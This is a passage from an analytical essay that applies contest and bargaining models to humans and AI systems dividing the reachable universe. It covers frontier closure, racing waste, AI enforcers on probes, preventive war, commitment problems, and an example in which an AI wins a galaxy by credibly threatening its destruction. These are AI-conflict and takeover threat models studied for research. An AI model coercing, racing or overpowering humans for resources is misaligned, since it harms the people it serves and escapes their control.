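The calculation also assumes that settlers can use new territory immediately. Armstrong and Sandberg's work suggests a delay of about 40 years, which would move the crossover for 2 percent growth from year 150 to year 190. The assumption of continued population growth matters much more. At 0.1 percent growth a year, the population would not overtake the frontier for 3,000 years, and if it stopped growing, territory per person would rise for as long as ships kept reaching new galaxies.

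Averages also don't show who can reach the new territory. If the edge of settlement moves outwards at the top speed, nobody who starts behind it can catch up. A discontented person at the centre would have nowhere unclaimed to go unless earlier settlers had left gaps. The direct valve would work only for people near the edge. People further in might gain from the indirect valve if others moved outwards and left jobs or space, but that chain of moves could be thousands of light-years long.

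### Neighbours

All these figures assume that no other civilisation is expanding. The physicist Jay Olson has modelled civilisations that spread through space in all directions and worked out how they would look from a distance. Robin Hanson and co-authors argued in 2021 that humans have appeared surprisingly early in cosmic history. They thought this early appearance would make sense if expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for new ones to arise.

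Neighbouring civilisations could make the frontier much smaller. Suppose each one is two billion light-years away, starts when we do and travels at nearly light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, we would meet them after about a billion years, one billion light-years from home. Our share would be about 0.02 percent of the volume inside Ord's limit, or some 4.5 million galaxies. Sandberg calculates that if such civilisations are common, it makes sense to aim for distances similar to the typical spacing between them. There is little to claim at shorter distances, and someone else has probably arrived first at longer ones.

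An empty sky is only weak evidence that the nearby galaxies are unclaimed. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half light speed would become visible from Earth only once it was halfway here. One moving at almost light speed would arrive soon after astronomers first saw it. Humans and AIs could therefore be dividing up galaxies that another civilisation had already set out to claim.

Still, other civilisations have had time to reach us. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that settlers travelling at half light speed who set out two billion years ago could have come from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. If they set out five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. Nobody has found any sign of such settlers, so expanding civilisations are probably rare, unless they have some reason to stay hidden.

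### Saving resources for a colder universe

An owner might prefer to leave a galaxy's resources unused for a very long time. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will cool as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that it will stop cooling after about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass, turned into energy and saved until then, could power more computation than the observable universe could now.

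Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed this in 2019. They argued that waiting helps only if a computer has to dump its waste heat into the background of space. The universe today contains plenty of other matter that could absorb the disorder a computer produces, so a civilisation could compute just as efficiently now.

If the original argument is right, a civilisation could gain far more by waiting than by acquiring new territory. Owners who waited would have less need to expand, and the 3/t calculation would matter less to them because it assumes immediate use. But they would have to guard enormous unused stores for over a trillion years. An impatient neighbour might see a saved galaxy as empty but owned, like Zubrin's medieval forests.

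### Is dark energy weakening?

The dates for arrival and separation assume that dark energy is constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and w is exactly −1 if dark energy never changes. Ord explains that if w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion continues to accelerate and ships can still reach only a finite number of galaxies. If w stays between −1/3 and 0, that limit disappears. If it stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

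The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In March 2025 its team published *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues), which favoured dark energy that changes over time. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) puts that result at 3.1σ when DESI's data are combined with measurements of radiation left over from the Big Bang. Adding measurements of supernovae (exploding stars) gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which set of supernova data the team used. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries.

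The evidence from 2026 is similar in strength:

- Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined the separate Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the Big Bang radiation and found a 3.0σ departure from a constant. Leaving out any one kind of data gave between 2.3σ and 3.2σ.
- *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference for changing dark energy in DESI data alone, and 2.8σ after adding the Big Bang radiation.
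- A catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points to change, as Lea reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026).

Errors in measuring the brightness of supernovae could produce a false signal, and *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) sets out how accurate those measurements need to be. Such errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Abbott and colleagues still found a 2.6σ signal without any supernovae. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling she was "very convinced" by the result (*Dark energy could be fading*, 2026).

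A team at Yonsei University went further in 2025 and suggested that the universe's expansion is not accelerating. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls that conclusion mistaken.

Dark energy could weaken without removing the limit. Abbott and colleagues' best estimate of w today is −0.82, at which expansion still accelerates. Their formula for how w changes is w = −0.82 − 0.63(1 − a), where a is the scale of space relative to today. If the formula held in the future, w would rise past −1/3 when space had stretched to about 1.8 times its present scale, roughly ten billion years from now. Acceleration would end before ships had reached half of the galaxies within Ord's limit, and galaxies now out of reach might become reachable.

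But cosmologists chose the formula to describe the past. Extended far enough into the future, it makes w grow without limit, which is not a credible forecast. Schilling mentions a remote possibility that expansion could reverse and the universe collapse. Galaxies that had been separating would then come back together, bringing their owners back together too.

Being able to travel without limit would not guarantee everyone an endless frontier either. Ord points out that a civilisation that could travel anywhere would eventually meet others on all sides, however rare they were. The 3/t calculation would hardly change, since it doesn't depend on dark energy. A population growing 2 percent a year would still overtake the frontier in about year 150.

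DESI finished its planned five-year survey in April 2026, having mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and EarthSky (2026) reports that it will continue observing into 2028. The first dark-energy results from the full survey should come in 2027, according to Particle.news' *DESI Completes Five-Year Survey With Record 3D Map of the Universe*. These results could show much more clearly whether dark energy has weakened so far, but not whether it will keep weakening for the tens of billions of years that ships would need.

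## Contest models: conflict over resources still unclaimed

In the safety-valve thesis, open land gives people somewhere to go, but rivals can also fight over it, as settlers did in Kansas in the 1850s. Economists study this rivalry with contest models, in which competitors spend resources to win a larger share of a prize. Such models usually predict that rivals spend heavily while much is left to win and stop once nothing is. If so, closing a frontier would end one kind of conflict rather than start it.

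### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a race to settle space. Settlers send out "seeds", ships that can build a colony from local materials. When a seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, it builds a colony that later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

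Hanson assumed only that settlers want different things, that each colony can do as it likes, and that the expansion lasts a long time. The settlers need not start out greedy, because colonies that spend their resources on comfort fall behind. After enough generations, everyone at the leading edge descends from settlers who did whatever kept them in front.

Suppose a colony at the edge launches 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives the trip. It founds 100 new colonies, though it needs only one to keep its place. A rival could have fewer descendants but get them further ahead by launching sooner with fewer seeds, or by aiming at more distant oases and losing more seeds on the way. Other colonies then have to do the same to keep up. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives, it founds N/A colonies on average. Competition at the edge pushes N/A down to 1, as colonies put everything they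 produce beyond replacing themselves into speed.

The same pressure makes settlers willing to devote enormous resources to tougher ships. If one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the danger per light-year raises the odds to one in a million, because the chance of surviving the trip becomes the square root of what it was. A million tougher seeds would then yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

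Behind the edge, nearly all of a colony's seeds leave at about the same time, and any settlers who remain may want to follow as soon as they can. The settlers use whatever supports fast growth and ignore the rest. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The paper's title suggests a bigger loss than the model shows. Hanson did not estimate what share of all resources the race would burn, so it could be half of a galaxy's resources or a millionth. He expected the settlers to leave vast amounts of matter unused. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight if aliens have already passed through.

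The leftovers could work as a safety valve, since a discontented person far behind the edge might settle what the racers had passed over. But Hanson also thought slower waves of settlers might follow the racers and take some of what was left.

Hanson's result depends on settlers being unable to coordinate, and he listed property rights among the things future models should include. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argued that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on any larger scale.

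### Two players and one spare galaxy

A much simpler model puts a number on the waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A burns an amount *a* of what it owns on the race, and player B burns *b*. Each wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total spending, so if A burns 0.3 and B burns 0.1, A gets three-quarters of it. A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

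As A burns more, its share of the new galaxy rises at a rate of b/(a + b)². A should keep burning more until that rate falls to 1, where the extra share no longer exceeds the extra amount burned. B faces the same choice, so *a* and *b* are equal, the condition becomes 1/(4a) = 1, and each player burns 0.25.

They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they would have if neither had burned anything. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, whereas an agreement to share would have given each 1. Neither can safely stop alone, because if B burned nothing while A still burned 0.25, A would win the whole second galaxy and B would be left with 0.5.

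Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how much people spend seeking favours from governments. If the prize is worth V galaxies, the condition becomes V/(4a) = 1, so each player burns V/4 and together they burn half the prize. But each has only 0.5 to burn, so once V is greater than 2, each burns everything it owns.

| Size of the prize (galaxies) | Each player burns | Each ends with | Each would have with an agreement | Share of all resources burned |
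|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 1% |

The top row shows the closed frontier. With nothing left to win, neither player wastes resources on fighting, so conflict in this model falls to zero when the land runs out. The safety-valve thesis predicts that it rises.

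This result requires that each player's half of the first galaxy is safe from the other. If the same spending could capture the other player's territory, there would still be something to fight over after the last unclaimed galaxy was gone. "Conflict" in the model also means only wasted fuel, so a race that burned half a galaxy without hurting anyone would count as more conflict than a terrible war that used very little energy.

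Waste increases with the number of competitors. When *n* equal players have enough resources to compete fully for a prize worth V, their total spending is V(n − 1)/n, so ten players together spend 90 percent of the prize's value. A single treaty between humans and AI systems would not prevent this if either side later split into factions that raced each other.

### How much would a real race burn?

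How much the two players burn depends heavily on whether they win galaxies one at a time. Suppose they compete for ten more galaxies in turn and use what they win to compete for the next. They burn half a galaxy in each contest, so they burn 5 of the 11 galaxies in total. If they instead launch at all ten at once from the galaxy they started with, they can burn at most that one.

Hanson's settlers move in many short hops. Sandberg notes that this gives selection many generations to act, while his own probes fly much further and need few generations. If ships can reach most galaxies directly from home, the racers will not yet hold most of the universe's resources when the race is decided. But direct flights may prove too unreliable, and then every newly settled galaxy would have tempting targets within range.

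A galaxy's energy is also hard to burn quickly. The Sun will radiate less than a tenth of 1 percent of its mass over ten billion years. Racers who could only collect starlight would leave almost all of the galaxy's energy for later, even if they used all the light they caught. To burn a large share of a galaxy in time to affect the race, they would need a way to turn matter directly into energy, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes.

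Making probes faster is a poor use of that energy. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed multiplies the energy a probe needs by about 3.5 and saves nine million years over a billion light-years. Going to 99.99 percent more than triples the energy again and saves only another 900,000 years.

Those shrinking gains alone would not stop a race, since a player who arrives one year early may still win the whole galaxy. The race slows when probes approach a physical limit on speed or when luck begins to matter more than speed. Near that limit, a grain of dust can destroy a small probe, and interstellar gas hits it like a beam of radiation.

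The contest model can include this with one more number, *r*, which measures how much spending affects the outcome. A's share of the prize becomes aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ), and each player spends rV/4. Setting r = 1 gives the original contest, in which the players together spend 50 percent of the prize's value. With r = 0.1, a player who spends twice as much as its rival wins about 52 percent of the prize, so both have little reason to spend, and their combined spending falls to 5 percent of the prize's value.

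Sandberg also finds that launching very fast probes would use only a tiny share of the reachable resources. He considers a probe so fast that collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang become a serious obstacle. To power a fleet of these probes, settlers would have to harvest a region with 464 times the radius needed for launches at 87 percent of light speed, which means about 100 million times the resources. But the solar system could supply the slower fleet, and roughly 10²² stars are within reach, so even the faster fleet would use about one part in 100 trillion of the total.

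Spending on more probes could be much more wasteful. Sandberg writes that once every probe is travelling at the speed limit, a competitor can still treat extra probes as lottery tickets. If doubling the number of probes nearly doubles the chance of winning, *r* is close to 1 again, and the players could use up a large part of the prize. Players might also send armed escorts, because a probe that lands just before its rival has had little time to build defences.

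Heavy waste is therefore possible, but only if settlers can burn galaxies quickly and extra probes or weapons keep improving their chances. Since both conditions must hold, it seems less likely than not that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the universe, though nobody has modelled the contest over numbers and weapons in enough detail to be confident.

### When one side is richer

In the toy contest, a player who does a quarter of the spending gets a quarter of the prize. Sandberg finds a more unequal outcome for two groups that start from the same place at the same time with the same technology. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to every target the poorer group has chosen and use its extra energy to make them faster. If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one gets everything.

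The poorer group could give up most of its targets and put all its energy into reaching a few. But if the richer group notices, it can shift its resources to match and still win. The poorer group's best hope is therefore secrecy. It might hide which galaxies it wants, or launch early while its rival is still waiting for better engines. Once both sides reach the speed limit, it can also gamble on risky probes and hope that its rival's probes fail.

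A poorer group can also win by gathering resources on the way. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a place 200 light-years from home. The first has 80 percent of the solar system's resources and flies straight there at 83 percent of light speed, taking 240 years. The second can reach only 55 percent of light speed, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. Instead, it settles nearby space first, uses the resources there for a much faster flight, and arrives after 214 years.

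This strategy works only if the second group gathers resources for between 7 and 40 years. If it stops sooner, it is still too slow, and if it takes longer, the first group has too great a lead. The strategy works better over longer distances, because a few years of gathering are a small part of the trip. But it succeeds only if the richer group makes a bad mistake, because that group could have claimed the same nearby resources first and then launched its own faster probes from there.

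A group that knows it will lose this kind of race has no reason to put resources into it, so the richer side could take the whole universe with very little waste. But the poorer group would have a strong reason to sabotage the launch. Suppose AI systems controlled nine-tenths of the solar system's industry and everyone could watch the preparations. On Sandberg's result, humans could expect no galaxies, rather than a tenth of them, unless the two sides agreed on shares before the launch.

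### Contests before the launch

Since the richer side wins, rivals have good reason to compete over who will be richer. That competition could end on Earth if one group gained control of the most powerful AI or nearly all industry, because it could then decide who launches anything. If no group managed this, rivals would next compete for the Sun's energy. There would be a separate contest over the galaxies only if several powers remained after that.

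A short head start could decide the contest for the Sun's energy. Suppose two rivals send machines to the asteroids to build solar collectors, and each side's power output doubles every year. If one starts three years earlier, it will have eight times as much power as the other until it begins to run short of material or sunlight. It could use that advantage to block or destroy the slower builder. Even without weapons, collectors close to the Sun can shade those further out, so each side might keep building closer in until its materials could no longer withstand the heat.

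It would not be easy to escape the conflict by leaving early for another star. A ship pushed by lasers from home would depend on them while accelerating, and a rival who dominated the solar system could switch them off or block the beam. A ship that carried all its own fuel would be slower or much more expensive.

These early contests are like the bottom rows of the table, where the players own very little compared with the prize and use up everything they own competing for it. The loss would be tiny relative to the universe, but it would be everything the people alive at the time had. If the contest model is a reasonable guide, competition over the galaxies is most dangerous near the beginning, when nearly all of them are still unclaimed. The safety-valve thesis implies that competition should be least dangerous then.

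Earth's economy could also grow so much with advanced AI that one group gains an unbeatable lead before anyone has built much in space. The contests for the Sun and the galaxies, and the waste they would cause, would then never happen, but that group would not need to share anything.

### An enforcer on every probe

In the toy contest, each player ends with 1 galaxy under an enforceable agreement and 0.75 without one, so each would gain by giving up anything less than 0.25 of a galaxy to have the agreement enforced. Finding an enforcer that can work across such distances would be hard. If the owner of one galaxy attacked another, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might prefer not to intervene.

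Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending the enforcer with each probe. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, takes the name from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. It credits the basic idea to a passage in *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project.

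Under the proposal, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, which would stay strong enough to overrule anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and followed rules against wasteful racing. It would also stop colonists from seizing other people's territory, creating suffering on a huge scale, or doing anything that could destroy other colonies.

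The last rule exists because some disasters might spread at the speed of light. One candidate is vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a bubble of altered physics would expand and destroy all the particles in its path. Nobody could punish a colony for this afterwards. Forethought argues that even if each colony were very unlikely to cause such a disaster, one of billions eventually would.

The enforcer could also make trade possible between people who will never meet. For example, someone in the Milky Way might agree to support a project valued by someone in Andromeda, who promises a favour in return. Without an enforcer, either side could need more than two million years to find out that the other had cheated. An enforcer in each place could let both make binding promises.

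Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. A bad set of rules might last for billions of years. Someone could rewrite the rules for their own benefit if they were easy to change, but rules that were too hard to change would block moral progress. If the enforcers were identical, a single flaw would put every colony at risk. Using many different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The enforcers would probably also have to watch every large factory, which some people would see as an intolerable loss of freedom and privacy.

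Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan unless people could get strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow rules. This is especially hard to guarantee in a bargain between humans and AI systems, because the enforcer would be an AI. Humans would need to be sure that it did not favour the AI systems, which would want the same assurance about whoever designed it. The two sides would also have to agree on the rules before the first launch, so the race for galaxies could easily become a struggle over who writes the rules.

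Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every star they can, and ideally once the expansion of space has cut the galaxies off from one another. The contest model supports part of this, because there is no race to police once nothing is left to win. But tens of billions of years could pass between the end of settlement and the final separation. If the enforcers switched off during that time, owners would have to defend their own galaxies, and a disaster could still spread. Waiting for separation would solve both problems, but it would not prevent cruelty inside a galaxy that nobody else could reach.

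### Who is competing, and for what?

The toy contest treats both players as single decision-makers who want as much matter as possible and care equally about all of it. Humans may not fit that description. Suppose they value a distant galaxy they will never visit half as much as the same amount of matter near home, while the AI systems value both equally. For a prize of one distant galaxy, the AI systems would then burn 0.22 and win two-thirds of it, while humans would burn 0.11 and win a third. Total waste is 0.33, down from 0.5 when both sides value the galaxy equally, but humans get a smaller share because they value it less.

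Hanson's model suggests a worse outcome, in which anyone who cares about anything except expansion will lose. But settlers with other goals could race first and pursue those goals later. The instructions for what to do after settling would be a tiny part of a probe's cargo. If carrying them slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over a trip of 10 billion light-years and arrive about four days late, which would matter far less than accidents on the way.

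In an endless universe, that small handicap would add up until the faster settlers took nearly everything. In ours, the limit on how far ships can travel ends the race before that happens. A fully claimed universe would be good for patient settlers, who could stop competing and start using what they had. But they would need a lot of self-control to wait that long, and they might never be able to stop competing if they had to keep arming themselves to hold their galaxies.

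AI researchers have debated whether a side with more resources can always protect its share. *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers a case in which unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. The hope is that humans can copy any strategy the AI uses. The essay cites Jessica Taylor's argument that if humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99 percent.

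That argument is about dividing a fixed total, but a race or a war can shrink the total. Suppose humans and an AI with equal power compete for a galaxy that only one of them can have. Humans assign a value of 10 to winning the galaxy, 7 to the AI winning it (because they would still like some of what the AI did there) and 0 to its destruction. The AI assigns 10 to winning and 0 to both other outcomes. Either side can launch an attack that has a 60 percent chance of winning the galaxy and a 40 percent chance of destroying it. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning.

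The AI expects 6 from attacking and 5 from waiting, so its threat to attack is credible. Humans expect 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 if it attacks, so they do better by conceding the galaxy, which leaves them with 7. They could make the same threat, but it wouldn't be credible because attacking would give them only 6. The AI gets the galaxy without a fight because it minds destruction less. Humans might avoid this if they could commit in advance to refusing such threats, or if they had something else to trade.

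These models also leave out the people the safety-valve thesis is about. A labourer who wanted a farm in Iowa was trying to get away from an employer, while the groups that sent armed men into Kansas were trying to control the territory. Open land could satisfy the labourer while provoking those groups. In space, the race would be among the powers able to launch the first probes, and most discontented people would be unable to launch one. Any relief they got from the frontier would depend on the winners letting them settle there.

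## Bargaining models: humans and AI when nothing is left to claim

A war uses up some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both can gain by settling, even when the total to be divided is fixed.

### Room for a deal

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states ever fight when both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them. Whatever division of territory a war would produce, they could agree to a similar one in advance and avoid the harm. He argued that there will nearly always be a settlement both sides prefer to war, so explaining a war requires showing why they failed to reach one.

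An invented example applies his model to humans and AI systems. All reachable matter is worth 100. If the two sides fight, humans win with probability 0.1, the winner takes everything, and the fight costs each side 5. Fighting is then worth

- 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 to humans, and
- 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 to the AI systems.

These add up to 90, so peace saves 10. Humans do better than fighting with any share above 5, and the AI systems do better if they give up less than 15, so both sides prefer any human share between 5 and 15 to war.

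Fearon's model does not determine which of these shares the two sides would choose. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If humans get *h*, that product is (*h* − 5)(15 − *h*). It is highest, at 25, when humans get 10 and each side gains 5. A share of 6 would give gains of 1 and 9, for a product of 9.

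Nash's solution divides the gains from avoiding war equally, but it doesn't make the overall division fair. Humans get a tenth of everything because they had a one-in-ten chance of winning a war.

The argument requires something the two sides can divide, and they can divide matter spread over some 20 billion galaxies. If both wanted the same single thing, such as the Earth, one could pay the other or they could draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia dons who avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a lottery with the same odds as a war would always be better than the war because it destroys nothing, but it is difficult to get the loser to accept the result.

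That leaves two main reasons why rational parties might fight. They may disagree about who would win and be unable to settle it by talking, since each has a reason to bluff. Even if they agree about everything else, one may doubt that the other will keep its word. Closing the frontier affects both problems and changes what each side can expect if the talks fail.

### Losing the option to leave

Unclaimed galaxies are an outside option in this bargain. If humans could abandon their home territory and claim galaxies worth 12 elsewhere, they would refuse any share below 12. The AI systems might prefer that humans leave, since the AI systems would then keep all 100 at home. Once somebody else has claimed those galaxies, humans return to a share of about 10 and the AI systems to 90, so both sides are worse off.

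The AI systems may be better able to leave than humans, because they can survive trips that would kill people. If they could claim 95 elsewhere without a fight, they would prefer that to the 90 they would get by staying, and humans could keep everything at home. If the frontier then closed, the AI systems would lose only 5, but humans would lose 90 because the AI systems would no longer have a reason to leave.

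This relief depends on AI systems no longer competing for nearby resources once they move to the frontier. A labourer who moved to Iowa gave up his job in Buffalo, but an AI system can send a copy of itself to a distant galaxy and still compete for the nearest one. An open frontier might therefore reduce conflict less for AI systems than it did for people.

Leaving can also be a way to escape the law. In *Outrunning the Law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) considered what happens in deep space when police chase criminals or powerful groups try to restrain weaker ones. They thought competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand en masse to claim as many resources as they could.

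Fleeing can work for the same reason that latecomers struggle to overtake fast probes. If fugitives leave at 99 percent of light speed and the police follow a year later at 99.9 percent, the police need about 110 years to catch up. Fugitives who stop at a star 50 light-years away arrive about six months before the police and can use that time to prepare.

A group that flees still needs somewhere to stop. In a fully claimed universe, every star already has an owner, who can turn the group away or hand it over. So one group's mass expansion would block another's escape, just as police probes would.

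But exit does not always require unclaimed land. The German craftsmen in Hegel's example moved from Hamburg to Altona, and the Swedish emigrants moved to a country that already had a government. If a fully claimed universe had many owners who wanted residents, unhappy people could move from one to another, and an owner who treated residents badly would lose them. The residents would give up only the ability to leave without anybody's permission. Being able to move between owners would help individuals more than it helped humanity in a bargain with AI systems, because people who move into someone else's galaxy gain a home but no territory of their own.

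### No growth to share

Potter's argument about abundance applies while humans and AI systems are still claiming galaxies, because new territory can give both more. Once every reachable galaxy is claimed, giving humans more means taking the same amount from the AI systems.

The original bargain does not depend on growth, since the 10 that both sides save by keeping the peace does not depend on whether the total is rising. Growth matters more if they later want to change the terms, perhaps because the first division rested on a mistake or one side's needs have changed. They can make the change out of new territory while the total is growing, but once it is fixed, one side has to give up territory, so whatever division exists at closure will tend to last.

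Better technology could still make each galaxy more valuable, but presumably only up to some limit, and a civilisation might reach that limit long before its probes reach the last galaxy.

Growth can also make peace harder. It is rarely even, and when one side grows faster, the balance of power shifts.

### When power stops shifting

Fearon used shifting power to explain preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before its position gets worse. He argued that the declining side may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack.

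In the example, the AI systems might offer humans 10 permanently while the human chance of winning a fight is 0.1. Suppose everyone knows that this chance will soon fall to 0.02, and that nearly all the benefits of owning galaxies come later. A fight after the fall would be worth 2 − 5 = −3 to humans and 93 to the AI systems. The AI systems would then have no reason to leave humans more than 7, whatever they had promised. How much humans get would depend on who sets the new terms.

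| Who sets the later terms | Human share | Is it better for humans to fight now, for an expected 5? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems dictate | 0 | Yes |
| Nash's solution | 2 | Yes |
| Humans dictate | 7 | No |

Fearon's own model assumes, as in the first row, that the rising side makes the demands. Humans then fight at once, although they will probably lose and both sides would have preferred to keep the original division of 10 and 90. The bargain fails because the AI systems cannot make a promise that will bind them later, which is known as a commitment problem.

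Powell derived a test that applies whichever side dictates the terms. Peace is bound to fail if the rising side's gain in power exceeds what peace saves. Here the value of fighting to the AI systems rises from 85 to 93, a gain of 8, and peace saves 10. A settlement is therefore possible, but only if humans get most of the later savings. If the human chance of winning had started at 0.2, the value of fighting to the AI systems would have risen from 75 to 93, a gain of 18. Humans could then expect 15 from fighting immediately, and the AI systems could not credibly promise them that much.

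Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore the most dangerous. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI development could produce such shifts. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data, but they sometimes gain abilities suddenly and may speed up their own improvement. He suggests capping the growth of their capabilities to slow the shift.

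After closure, the AI systems could no longer grow stronger by claiming new matter. If technology had also reached its limits, the human chance of winning would stay at 0.02. Humans would have no reason to attack, because waiting would not make their position worse. But they would probably be living on a share of about 2, not 10. Closure could make peace more secure but its terms much worse for the weaker side. The most dangerous time would be just before closure, when humans could see their bargaining position disappearing.

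A rising power can sometimes reduce this danger by giving up some of its advantage. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. AI systems could do something similar by helping humans build defences strong enough to keep their chance of winning at 0.1.

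Some bargains themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the new position to demand more. Goldstein thinks disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves, or whether humans may switch them off, would be hard to settle for the same reason.

Disputes over individual galaxies may be easier to settle. As Powell explains, Fearon later showed that if each small transfer of territory changes the odds of winning only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the border without fighting. War requires a sudden jump in the odds. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys a tenth of the total, the jump has to be at least 11 percentage points to make war certain. One galaxy among billions is unlikely to shift the odds that much, but control of a new weapon, or of the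 machines that enforce an agreement, might.

Power could also continue to shift after closure, even if borders stay fixed, since owners may use their matter at different speeds. If two neighbours start with equal holdings, and one burns half of its energy while the other saves everything for a colder universe, the saver ends up with twice as much. The spender can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack early, just as humans did when their chance of winning was about to fall.

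### What could still break the peace

Guarding a border costs something even when the balance of power is stable. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

If the two sides together use 12 of their 100 for defence over the whole future, peace leaves them 88 to share, while fighting leaves them 90, so at least one side must expect more from war than from continued peace. In a fully claimed universe, owners might have to guard their galaxies for tens of billions of years until causal separation, so even a small amount used for defence each year could add up. The incentive to fight is weaker if there are many neighbours, because defeating one would not let the winner disarm.

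Who strikes first also matters. If humans have a 16 percent chance of winning when they attack and a 4 percent chance when they are attacked, they will want at least 11 to refrain from attacking, but the AI systems will give up no more than 9. Both would still rather share than fight, but neither can trust the other not to attack first. Ships travelling at almost the speed of light would make this worse, because they would arrive soon after anyone could see them coming.

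Disagreement about strength has the same effect. If humans think they have a 25 percent chance of winning, they will demand at least 20, while AI systems that put it at 10 percent will offer at most 15. With these costs, a gap of more than ten percentage points is enough to prevent a deal.

Goldstein thinks such gaps are especially likely between humans and AI systems. Test scores do not translate into chances of winning a war, the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and they have no earlier wars to learn from. A long peace after closure would give both sides time to learn about each other, but news from other galaxies would be millions of years old.

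In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which includes negotiations over the rules for settling space among its examples, DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems may be able to make binding promises in ways that humans cannot. An AI system might, for instance, let others inspect its code, or it might build a successor that cannot break the agreement. Such promises could keep the human share from falling, because the AI systems could guarantee humans 10 whatever happened later.

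But the ability to make commitments could also cause fights. If humans bind themselves to reject anything below 14 and the AI systems bind themselves to offer no more than 6, they will fight even though both would prefer a human share of 10 to fighting. Whoever commits first has an advantage, provided the other side finds out in time, which may not happen over intergalactic distances.

### When one side is far stronger

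Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. He thinks bargaining models stop applying when one side is vastly stronger, because that side would lose very little by fighting.

In the example, the most that the AI systems will give up is the human chance of winning times 100, plus the AI systems' cost of fighting. With a human chance of 0.02 and a cost of 5, that is 7. If the cost falls to 0.1, which is closer to that extreme, the most they will give up is 2.1, and Nash's solution leaves humans with nothing because they have far more to lose from a fight. The AI systems would then need some other reason to leave humans alone. Humans might have something to sell, the AI systems might not want everything, or humans might be able to make their territory worthless to a conqueror.

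### Something to sell

The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems legal rights to protect humans. In their view, humans and AI systems are by default in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does best by disabling or destroying it, although both would be better off at peace. A law against needlessly harming AI systems would change little. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could make many small deals. Each would then have a stream of future profits to lose by attacking.

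In the example, if continued trade is worth 4 to each side, the AI systems will give up as much as 6.1 rather than 2.1 to avoid a war.

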